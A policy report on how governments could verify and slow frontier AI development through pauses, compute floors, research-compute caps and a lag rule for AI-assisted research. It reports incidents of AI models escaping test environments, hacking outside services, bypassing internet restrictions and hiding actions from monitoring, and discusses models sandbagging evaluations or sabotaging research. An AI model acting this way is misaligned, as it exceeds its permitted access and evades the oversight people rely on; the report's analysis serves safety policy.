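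Most of the parts already exist. Fast taps run in automated trading networks, including at the German stock exchange. But Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that the field still needed demonstrations and pilots. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, are a particular problem because electrical signals are harder to split than light. He expects taps for these cables to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

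Work on converting data centres to inference-only use is no further along. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised in July 2026, Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build the conversion kits.

Power sensors could check whether a company's declared work accounts for all the electricity its chips use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw during training, inference and other work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month programme in which one side builds monitoring hardware and the other tries to break it. One of its targets is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error could equal the work of 10,000 chips, so power sensors would need support from other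 checks. Lucid Computing sells this kind of technology, but it cites a review by Amodo Design that ranks adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field.

### Which rules are easy to check

Harack and colleagues rate agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. States could already verify deals to pool resources for a shared project, and deals to share chips or knowledge about AI risks if the sender accepts some risk of misuse. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, which most fallback measures need, but could after five years. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify after five years.

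Choussat and Khoja think that inspections could start without new technology. They disagree with Harack and colleagues mostly because the two papers make different assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for difficult conditions. They assume that training works well across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may cover even secret military uses. Inspectors would then have to verify compliance without learning anything sensitive. Choussat and Khoja drop that requirement. Governments that can accept revealing sensitive information to inspectors could start with inspections, while others would have to wait for devices that can check compliance without revealing it.

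A shutdown is the easiest rule to check, followed by a ban on large training runs. Such runs occupy thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for that scale. A cap on research compute is harder to check because inspectors must sort jobs by purpose. A limit on AI-run research is harder still, since an approved model may be doing forbidden work on approved chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes forbidden use of approved models as the most challenging violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch secret training.

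No government has used most of these checks on an AI company, so the set-up times below are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can see | Time to set up | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large sites and whether they are running | Available now | None |
| Sales records | Who bought most chips, but not where they are or what they do | Weeks to months | Chip makers and sellers must keep honest records |
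| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know and will tell | Weeks to months | Staff must believe that someone will protect them |
| Whole-lab inspection | Code, messages, logs and computing jobs at known companies | Months at home, probably longer abroad | Companies must trust inspectors with secrets; inspectors must trust the records |
| Inference-only conversion | Whether the wiring still prevents fast training, but not what the models do | Months to years, once kits exist | Inspectors need access to the building, but not to the data |
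| Network taps with re-runs | What a random sample of jobs did | One to two years | Each side needs to trust only its own computers |
| Power sensors | Whether declared work matches the electricity used | One to several years | Both sides must accept the sensors |
| Security features in chips | Potentially everything a chip does | Several years, perhaps with new chips | Both sides must trust the chip's design and manufacture |

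## Stopping frontier training for a few months

Inspectors can check a complete stop more easily than a partial limit, so governments could use a temporary ban on training as their first fallback. Companies would keep running the models they already have but would not be allowed to build better ones. No government has ordered such a stop, but in 2026 two leading companies paused parts of their own training.

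### Sending all compute to customers

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the United States to slow its own companies, starting with a temporary pause. One way to enforce the pause is to make each frontier company use its compute only for external inference. Any chips that customers don't use would stand idle. This would leave no compute for training or experiments, so the company couldn't improve its unreleased models. The group thinks the US government could require this today with almost no preparation.

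The rule is simple to audit because inspectors only have to check that each computing job serves a real customer, not decide whether research is dangerous. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access to the company.

Some progress would continue during the pause. Engineers could find ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips would do more work when the pause ended. Companies could also prepare training data for later. For example, an outside firm could pay to have a model solve thousands of problems, grade the answers and sell the best ones back to the developer. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on their customers' data. Auditors would need to keep enforcing that promise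 after the pause, because that is when the data would become useful.

The pause would also stop any safety research that needs a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt this work, but it expects auditors to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, and some safety research also improves capabilities. It therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that let some training resume, such as partial compute floors. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far away, the group thinks it might be best to skip the pause and go straight to those rules.

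### Why two countries might have to switch off most chips

The same rule is harder to enforce between rival countries. An American company that lied to American auditors would risk prosecution, but a company cheating on an international deal might have its own government's help. That government could forge records, coach staff or tamper with equipment before inspectors arrived. The AI Futures Project thinks an international version of the 100% rule is plausible but doubts that governments could make it robust enough quickly.

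Without network taps or inference-only data centres, inspectors could confirm little beyond whether a site was running, so unprepared countries might have to shut down most of their chips. Inspectors would still have to watch the ones that stayed on. If 10% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e kept running, and someone could use those 2 million as one cluster, they could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about six days, on the assumptions used earlier. The remaining chips would therefore have to be few enough, or scattered enough, for inspectors to supervise closely.

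A shutdown would also do far more economic damage than the domestic rule, which lets companies keep selling access to their models. Customers would lose services they depend on, and governments would probably face strong pressure to end the shutdown early. Plan A avoids most of this damage by having the conversion equipment ready before the pause begins.

### An interim deal made in weeks

Governments may have little time to prepare. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, expects the decision to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days, more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. In September 2026 he outlined what might happen after an American president decided to act.

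His plan begins with a scramble of two to four weeks in which the government negotiates an interim deal. That deal gives officials about three months to work out a durable agreement with more countries and better verification, perhaps involving Congress. In the final phase, people build superintelligence if they want it and have worked out how to do so safely.

The interim deal would be milder than the 100% rule. Wildeford wants to stop before recursive self-improvement, not to stop all training immediately. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems build better AI systems that can then do the same. The deal might place strict requirements on data centres above a certain size, to delay any training run that could produce a model capable of this. The leading American companies would sign a charter that set out what they would not do and how they would prove it to each other and to the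 government. Signing would be voluntary, though the government could offer rewards or threaten penalties.

The United States could start some of this alone because it has a lead over China, but Wildeford thinks it should not go far without a deal. Governments would check compliance using methods they already trust, such as spies, satellites and inspections, and concentrate on the few data centres capable of the largest training runs. Meanwhile, they would pay for a crash programme to develop better verification tools, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American project to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

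Wildeford thinks an imperfect deal with China would be a better way to get reliable verification technology than holding off on any deal until the technology exists, which some people think the United States should do. He estimates that the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff now work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and he would not be surprised if a crisis multiplied that number by 100 to 1,000. But officials in a crisis would not trust complicated devices they had never used. He therefore wants today's researchers to concentrate on tools that governments could use in the first few weeks, and to leave more elaborate ones until later.

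This is a good argument for starting early, but the interim deal might not stop the right things. Wildeford says it is an open question how anyone would know that companies were close to recursive self-improvement. AI systems already do some AI research, so there may be no obvious point at which to stop. Focusing on a few data centres makes sense for a single huge training run, but AI agents could do research on chips in many smaller data centres.

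### What companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave an update in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused more work in September after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and the company announced the pause that followed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

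The summer pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a type of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it to score higher. The tasks, tools and scoring rules make up an environment.

| Company | What it paused | How long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Yes, by 18 August |
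| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October, except for the model in the incident, which OpenAI will not train further |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments on unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly, by 31 August; it is unclear whether the rest has restarted |

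The end date of the September pause comes from an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Companies can evidently stop some work very quickly. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. But in the September incident, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's procedure, as described in August, was for staff to pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. A delay of a few hours matters little in a three-month pause, but companies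 evidently need to decide beforehand who can stop a run and on what evidence.

Restarting took longer. OpenAI reviewed each type of job separately, and on 18 August many jobs involving Astra, the model it was preparing for release, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference.

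These pauses were much narrower than the one the AI Futures Project proposes. Fortune notes that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest runs were on hold, and neither company announced that it was stopping pre-training in the summer. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that neither company fully paused. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around the same time, probably because it had finished training the model well before. A ban on training may therefore not visibly affect products for weeks or months.

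OpenAI's September pause came closest to the 100% rule because it also covered internal inference, but OpenAI still used AI internally to test its security. Teams of AI agents attacked its research systems and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed training. A strict 100% rule would have forbidden this work, so a government would probably need to exempt security testing and have auditors make sure that nobody used the exemption for other research.

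Most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

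A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards, although it later disclosed that it had paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. A legal requirement to pause would at least apply to both companies.

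### Whether a short pause comes at the wrong time

The best-known proposal for a short pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that such a pause comes at the wrong level of capability. He says preparation is most useful during a critical window just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems similar to the ones they are worried about and use them to help prepare.

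Suppose the window will open in 18 months and AI progress will take 12 months to pass through it. A six-month pause today would delay the window by up to six months, but the window would still last 12 months. The same pause inside the window would extend it to 18 months, giving researchers more time to work there. However, nobody knows exactly when the window will open, and pausing too early also delays evidence that might help researchers work that out.

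An early pause could even shorten the critical window. While training is paused, engineers keep developing better chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, companies can use these improvements all at once, and capabilities catch up quickly. Calero calls the accumulated potential an overhang. He doesn't expect it to cancel the whole delay, but if the catch-up happens during that window, it will leave less time to prepare than if nobody had paused. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern that unused compute could accumulate under a long international agreement and cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

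The growth rates given earlier allow a rough estimate of the jump after a pause. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the first training run after a six-month pause could have the effect of about 3.1 times as much compute as a run just before it, or about 1.8 times after a three-month pause. The 100% rule should produce a smaller jump than a ban on large training runs alone, because it also stops the experiments that researchers use to improve algorithms. If algorithms made no progress at all, the extra chips would still increase compute by a factor of about 1.8 after six months and 1.3 after three.

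Calero prefers limits that rise gradually, so that companies move slowly through the window. But he accepts that a pause could be right if danger arrives suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that even slow progress would be too fast. A pause could also be right if preparing early is nearly as useful as preparing close to the danger. The AI Futures Project partly avoids the timing problem by linking its advice to a level of capability. It is confident that aggressive slowing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its members' median dates for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about how valuable it would be to start slowing now.

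The best reply to Calero is that governments can use an early pause to build better rules, even if it adds no time to the critical window. The company pauses offer some support for this. In April 2026, before its summer incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month so staff could rebuild the system and its review process. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. During its September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI may have been working on these guidelines anyway.

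Governments would have more to do. Three months might be enough for one country to place auditors in its own companies, especially if it had chosen them beforehand. It is probably too short to set up an international system that relies on network taps, which would take one to two years. Unless the crash programme were much faster than that, the two governments would have to renew the interim deal several times or give each other's inspectors far more access than they would like.

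## Capping the compute that goes into AI research

When a pause ends, governments need a rule that lets some research resume without letting companies race again. The AI Futures Project proposes compute floors, which require each company to devote at least a set share of its compute to specified uses. In its example, 70% goes to external inference and 25% to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities R&D, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that help with both.

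Either floor would slow research by itself if it were high enough. The group prefers both because external inference earns money and some safety research needs a lot of compute. Embedded auditors would check how companies used their compute. Every frontier company would face the same percentages, so it would be hard for a government to use them against a company it disliked.

### What companies spend on research now

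The floors would drastically change how the leading companies use their compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers took at most 27%. A year earlier, the in-house share was at least 52%. The example floors would have left about $450 million for capabilities R&D in that half-year, compared with the at least $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on all in-house uses.

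OpenAI's split is more even. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, with more going to R&D the year before. But the research share may rise again. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, internal documents project that the company will spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion (about two-thirds) going to training.

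Anthropic could probably sell much of the compute that the floors freed, since its filing says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. But external inference would have to more than double to reach 70%, so prices would probably fall. Companies are also unlikely to adopt floors voluntarily. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

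### Publishing safety research instead of judging it

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, just as they would during a pause, and a safety floor would give companies a strong reason to label capabilities research as safety research. The label would often be partly accurate, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

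The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the research they do with the compute reserved for safety, an idea it credits to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay for all of it and then give the results to its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published everything, and outsiders could spot the most blatant abuses. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits that do safety research.

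Requiring companies to publish all their code could make the research less useful. They would avoid running safety experiments on their best production systems, because rivals could copy those systems. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company still published any progress in capabilities.

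The group is unsure about these details, so it would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of that compute for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute seemed to be producing safety research without much capabilities progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25%. The group recommends piloting a safety floor of 5–20% now, before any emergency.

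Publication is a weaker deterrent when a company can use a new method better than its rivals can, for instance because it has more chips. Publication also gives the method to companies in countries that have no floor. The AI Futures Project considers an alternative in which safety research stays private. Auditors would check that the research was about safety and estimate how much the company could gain by applying it to its main models, and regulators would adjust the floor to match. This avoids giving methods away, but it relies on auditors and regulators to make the kind of judgement that publication was meant to replace.

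### Keeping research out of the customers' share

The 70% floor works only if the compute that serves customers doesn't also help the company train its next model. This makes the bans on buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data even more important than during a pause. Without them, a company could immediately use its 5% to train on that data.

Generating training data takes a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that, once AI systems do most of the research, a leading company will use about 20% of its compute to generate data and 35% for experiments. If the company bought that data from a customer instead, the work would count as external inference, and the company could use its whole 5% allowance for experiments and training.

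The customer wouldn't even need to use the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so other firms have plenty of compute to run open models and sell the output. A ban on buying AI-generated data covers this too. Auditors could look for purchases in the company's accounts, but they would have to inspect its training datasets to find out whether it had used customers' conversations.

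### How much slower research would go

The effect of a cap depends on how much research relies on compute. For example, a company might cut the share of its compute used for research from 60%, which is between the current figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, to 10%. The AI Futures Project models an effective share of 10%, made up of the permitted 5% and another 5% to allow for safety research that also improves capabilities.

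The company's effective research compute has then fallen to one-sixth of its previous level. If the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power *e*, the new speed is 6^(−*e*) times the old speed.

| Exponent *e* | Speed after the cut | Time to make one year's progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 49% | 2.0 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2.4 years |
| 0.7 | 29% | 3.5 years |
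| 1 | 17% | 6 years |

Nobody has a reliable value for the exponent. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* assumes 0.5 as a starting point, but in its model the exponent changes with the balance between compute and labour. The model gives the pace of software progress, *Y*, from research compute, *K*, and the cognitive work of people and AI systems, *L*:

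*Y* = (0.5*K*^ρ + 0.5*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The essay's example uses ρ = −0.2, which means they replace each other poorly. With *K* and *L* both starting at 1, a sixfold cut in *K* reduces the speed to 38%, slightly below the 41% in the table. If AI systems have already made labour 1,000 times more plentiful, the same cut reduces the speed to 23%, because compute is then the scarcer input and cutting it slows research more. The real effect could be larger, because the AI systems doing the research also run on the capped compute. If both inputs were cut sixfold, the speed would fall to 17%.

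Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave very different answers, perhaps because four companies over eleven years provide too little data.

Because the effect is so uncertain, the AI Futures Project would have regulators measure capabilities directly and adjust the floors as they went. Regulators could use a score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and add some private tests that companies couldn't prepare for. Auditors would need to test unreleased models as well as public ones. A company might train a model to do badly on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills and having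 AI systems search the company's research for signs of such a plan.

The group also ran the floors through its forecasting model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder. In the model, a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability. One reason is that halving the speed of a ten-month stage adds ten months, while halving the speed of a one-month stage adds only one. If progress accelerates as AI systems take over research, the most dangerous stages will be the short ones. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the extra time to come at higher levels of capability, because time is more useful when more capable AI systems can help with safety research.

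### Why a percentage may not be enough

A percentage cap also allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. If the company in the illustration expands its total compute 2.5-fold a year, 10% of its total will match the original 60% in about two years. Research will still be slower than without the rule, but it will have as much compute as when the government decided to act.

Recent growth has been faster than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the company's research compute would return to its old level in under 16 months. At the 3.3-fold annual growth of world capacity, it would take 18 months. A government that wants a lasting limit therefore needs to cap the absolute amount of research compute or keep lowering the allowed percentage.

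Calero proposes an absolute cap on the compute each company can devote to R&D in a year. He targets all R&D rather than only the large training runs because most of the work on better algorithms happens outside them. Denain and Wu (2026) support this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimating that the runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

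Calero would add three further rules to the cap:

- A progressive tax would apply to research compute just below the cap, starting at a level high enough to spare small companies.
- A separate limit would apply to the size of any single training run.
- Companies could earn a higher R&D cap with an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the extra research would stay below an agreed level of risk.

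Calero uses both a cap and a tax because they suit different harms. If the danger rises suddenly past some point, a cap keeps companies below it more reliably than a tax, whose effect on their behaviour is hard to predict. If the harm grows smoothly, a tax lets the most valuable work continue and makes companies give up the rest. The tax weakens over time, since companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more productive. Calero sees this as partly an advantage because it relieves some of the pressure that builds up behind a fixed cap.

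The limit on single runs would block large training runs that the floors still allow. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is about 87,000. Under the assumptions used earlier for hidden sites, those chips could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about four and a half months. The company would have nothing left for experiments during that time, but it might accept that if it already knew what it wanted to train.

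An absolute cap has the drawback of restraining the leaders most. Under the 5% rule, OpenAI would have nearly three times as much research compute as xAI, because it has nearly three times as many chips. Under a cap of 60,000 H100e per company, both could use the same amount. Calero accepts that this would help followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. It would also leave more companies close enough to the frontier to cause trouble when the cap ended.

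### Taxing the most capable systems

A cap on research does little to protect jobs in the short run, because companies can keep selling the models they already have. To address mass unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the capability of the AI system. He prefers this to a flat rate because weaker systems may mostly help workers, while stronger ones may replace them. The tax would also raise money when governments might be losing wage tax revenue.

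Calero is less confident about this proposal than about the R&D cap. More capable AI might create new tasks for people instead of replacing them, so he would wait to see what happened. If job losses depended on how much AI was used, regardless of its capability, a flat tax would work better, and if there were few losses he wouldn't impose a tax. Systems are also hard to rank by capability, since the compute used for each answer is only a rough guide. And if the tax were too high, companies could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

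### Redirecting compute after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a more conditional rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes models safer and society better able to withstand them.

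IFP's version directs compute to similar uses as the floors, but it could permit much faster progress. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so long as the riskiest research didn't run out of control. The floors cut research by a set amount from the day they take effect, whereas IFP's version changes nothing until someone crosses a threshold. This makes it easier to accept for sceptics who doubt that AI can automate its own development, because they expect the rule never to apply.

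The proposal leaves the numbers to guidelines that IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write with the companies and outside experts. These would set the thresholds, suggest how to divide resources between capabilities and safety, and explain how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies in business. IFP doesn't argue that conditions today justify such a shift, or that anyone should commit to one yet. It sees the main benefit as having a plan ready, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

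A threshold also has to trigger early enough. IFP itself warns that the acceleration could come quickly and with little warning. If it took several months to agree that a company had crossed the threshold and then move its resources, the company might be well past it by then. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about waiting for the Automated Coder milestone, since AI may have passed more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that it has reached that one.

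### How companies could get round a cap

The simplest way to cheat is to label research as something else, for example by recording experiments as inference. A company could also split itself into several legal entities that each stay below the cap, so Calero would need a way to add up the compute of related companies. He would also count any compute a company controls or buys access to if the output helps its R&D. Some cases would still be arguable, such as a model the company uses internally for its finances.

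Calero suggests measuring R&D compute as the total FLOP of all research activity, including failed runs, because spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so the same spending buys less computation. A cap on FLOP is therefore more lenient towards experiments than a cap on spending.

As a rough check, auditors could subtract a company's inference compute from its total and see whether the remainder matches its declared research compute. A false inference figure would defeat this check unless auditors could confirm that real customers made the requests. The limit on single training runs helps because a huge run is hard to disguise. Small experiments are much easier to hide, and the investigation of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that many useful methods come from very small ones.

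Even honest companies would keep finding better algorithms. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and that the cap halves this pace. After a little over three years, the company in the illustration could use 10% of its original compute to train a model as capable as one that would once have needed 60%.

It could happen sooner if AI systems speed up the search for algorithms. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this possibility with research compute held constant, which is roughly what an absolute cap would do. In the model, recursive self-improvement can continue without new chips. Researchers disagree about whether it would speed up or fade out. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* says that nobody can yet measure the most important unknown or compare it with anything in the past.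 The AI Futures Project and Erdil and Besiroglu have very different intuitions about that unknown.

Progress could also jump when a cap ended, as it could after a pause, and the jump would be more dangerous after a stricter cap. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year for two years while research was held to 10% of it, returning to 60% would raise research compute sixfold. If the government had instead frozen research compute at the amount left after the initial cut, the increase would be about 37-fold. If progress scales with research compute to the power of 0.4, it would suddenly be about twice as fast in the first case and four times as fast in the second.

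Unused research methods add to the jump. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if companies publish algorithms that nobody may use, a country or company that breaks the rules can adopt them all almost at once. Much less would be published under the floors than under Plan A, but the safety share would still produce some useful methods. Calero warns that the temptation to cheat grows with the size of the possible jump, and that more actors can afford to exceed the limit as doing so becomes cheaper. The gradually rising limits he prefers would reduce some of this risk, although each increase gives up part of the delay.

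## Limiting AI-run research and the risk a company may take

A cap on research compute applies equally to safe and dangerous research, so a company can use its whole allowance on the most dangerous work. Governments could instead limit how companies use AI in AI R&D, or cap the risk each company may create. These rules would target the danger more directly, but auditors would have to judge what an AI system is doing or how risky a company is, and both are harder to measure than compute.

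### The nine-month lag rule

The AI Futures Project suggests a lag rule as its third option for slowing American companies. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist with AI R&D. Nine months is the group's best guess. Companies could still train new models and sell them to customers immediately, but their own researchers would have to use older ones.

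The faster models are improving, the more researchers lose by using older ones. A common measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, a model *m* months behind the newest can handle tasks 2^(−*m*/*d*) times as long. With a doubling time of four months and a lag of nine, that is 2^(−2.25), or about one fifth as long. If the newest model could complete a 20-hour task, the models allowed in research could complete tasks of about four hours.

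IFP cites a longer doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering tasks. The table compares these two rates with a doubling every two months, which is imaginable if AI systems take over much of the research. The shorter lags are ones Anthropic has adopted or its chief executive recommends.

| Lag | Task length if it doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
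| 14 days | 96% of the newest model's | 92% | 85% |
| 60 days | 82% | 71% | 50% |
| 90 days | 75% | 60% | 36% |
| 9 months | 41% | 21% | 4% |

The rule therefore restricts companies most when progress is fastest. It also slows the loop in which each new model helps build the next. Because a model has to wait nine months before it can help, a company could complete at most two rounds in 18 months, however quickly it trained. With a 14-day wait, it could in theory complete 39.

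In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the rule leads to faster progress than compute floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants. Like IFP's thresholds, the rule may also be acceptable to sceptics of rapid self-improvement, who expect to lose little by it.

The group sees two further benefits in the rule. An AI system that helps with research might sabotage it or train the next model to share its goals, and the rule would delay the point at which research models are capable of this. The public would also get new models before the company's researchers could use them, so outsiders would see what AI could do before it affected the next generation of models.

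### What the rule would change today

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimates the capabilities of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

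If AI accounts for between half and all of the extra speed, removing its contribution would have slowed progress by about 24% to 47%. This estimate ignores any help AI gave before October 2025. A nine-month lag would probably have slowed progress less than removing AI completely, because researchers could still have used older models.

Staff seem to get much more help from newer models. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews and can't describe the whole research process, whose pace has only about doubled. Still, they suggest that even a lag of a few months would matter.

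Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At the end of October, a nine-month lag would have kept all of them out of research, and a 90-day lag would have allowed only the one from July.

Anthropic has since begun a much weaker version of the rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. It does, but with a new model every month or two, researchers under the 14-day wait would still have the newest one most of the time. The trial may be more useful for testing whether a company can separate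 AI R&D from its other work.

### What auditors would have to recognise

Usage logs should show which model an employee or an AI agent used. Deciding whether the work counted as AI R&D is harder. Fixing a bug in the training code clearly counts, unlike fixing one in the billing system. But an engineer who makes models cheaper to run for customers may also make AI researchers cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw this line with some iteration.

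Ideally, the AI Futures Project would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. One reason for an exemption is security testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests that use the company's strongest models. Models from nine months ago would be a poor substitute, because the research systems have to contain the new ones. But companies could use each exemption to disguise forbidden work, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to abuse. One compromise is to allow AI-assisted safety research only on the compute that a company must devote to published safety work.

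Regulators would also need to define when a model has finished training. Otherwise a company could improve a nine-month-old model with new post-training and still count it as nine months old. A model's age should be measured from the last time the company changed its parameters.

A developer could also get around the lag rule by buying AI research that its customers did with the newest model. A ban on buying AI-generated data might not cover code or ideas for experiments, so the lag rule would have to cover research that a company pays others to do.

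### Capability caps and bans on autonomous research

Instead of imposing a waiting period, a government could allow only models that score below a set limit, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to help with research. This would rule out an old model that the company had improved past the limit. However, auditors would have to test every model used for research, including unreleased ones.

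The unreleased models matter because public evidence can miss an acceleration. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the acceleration is visible only when the companies' internal models are included.

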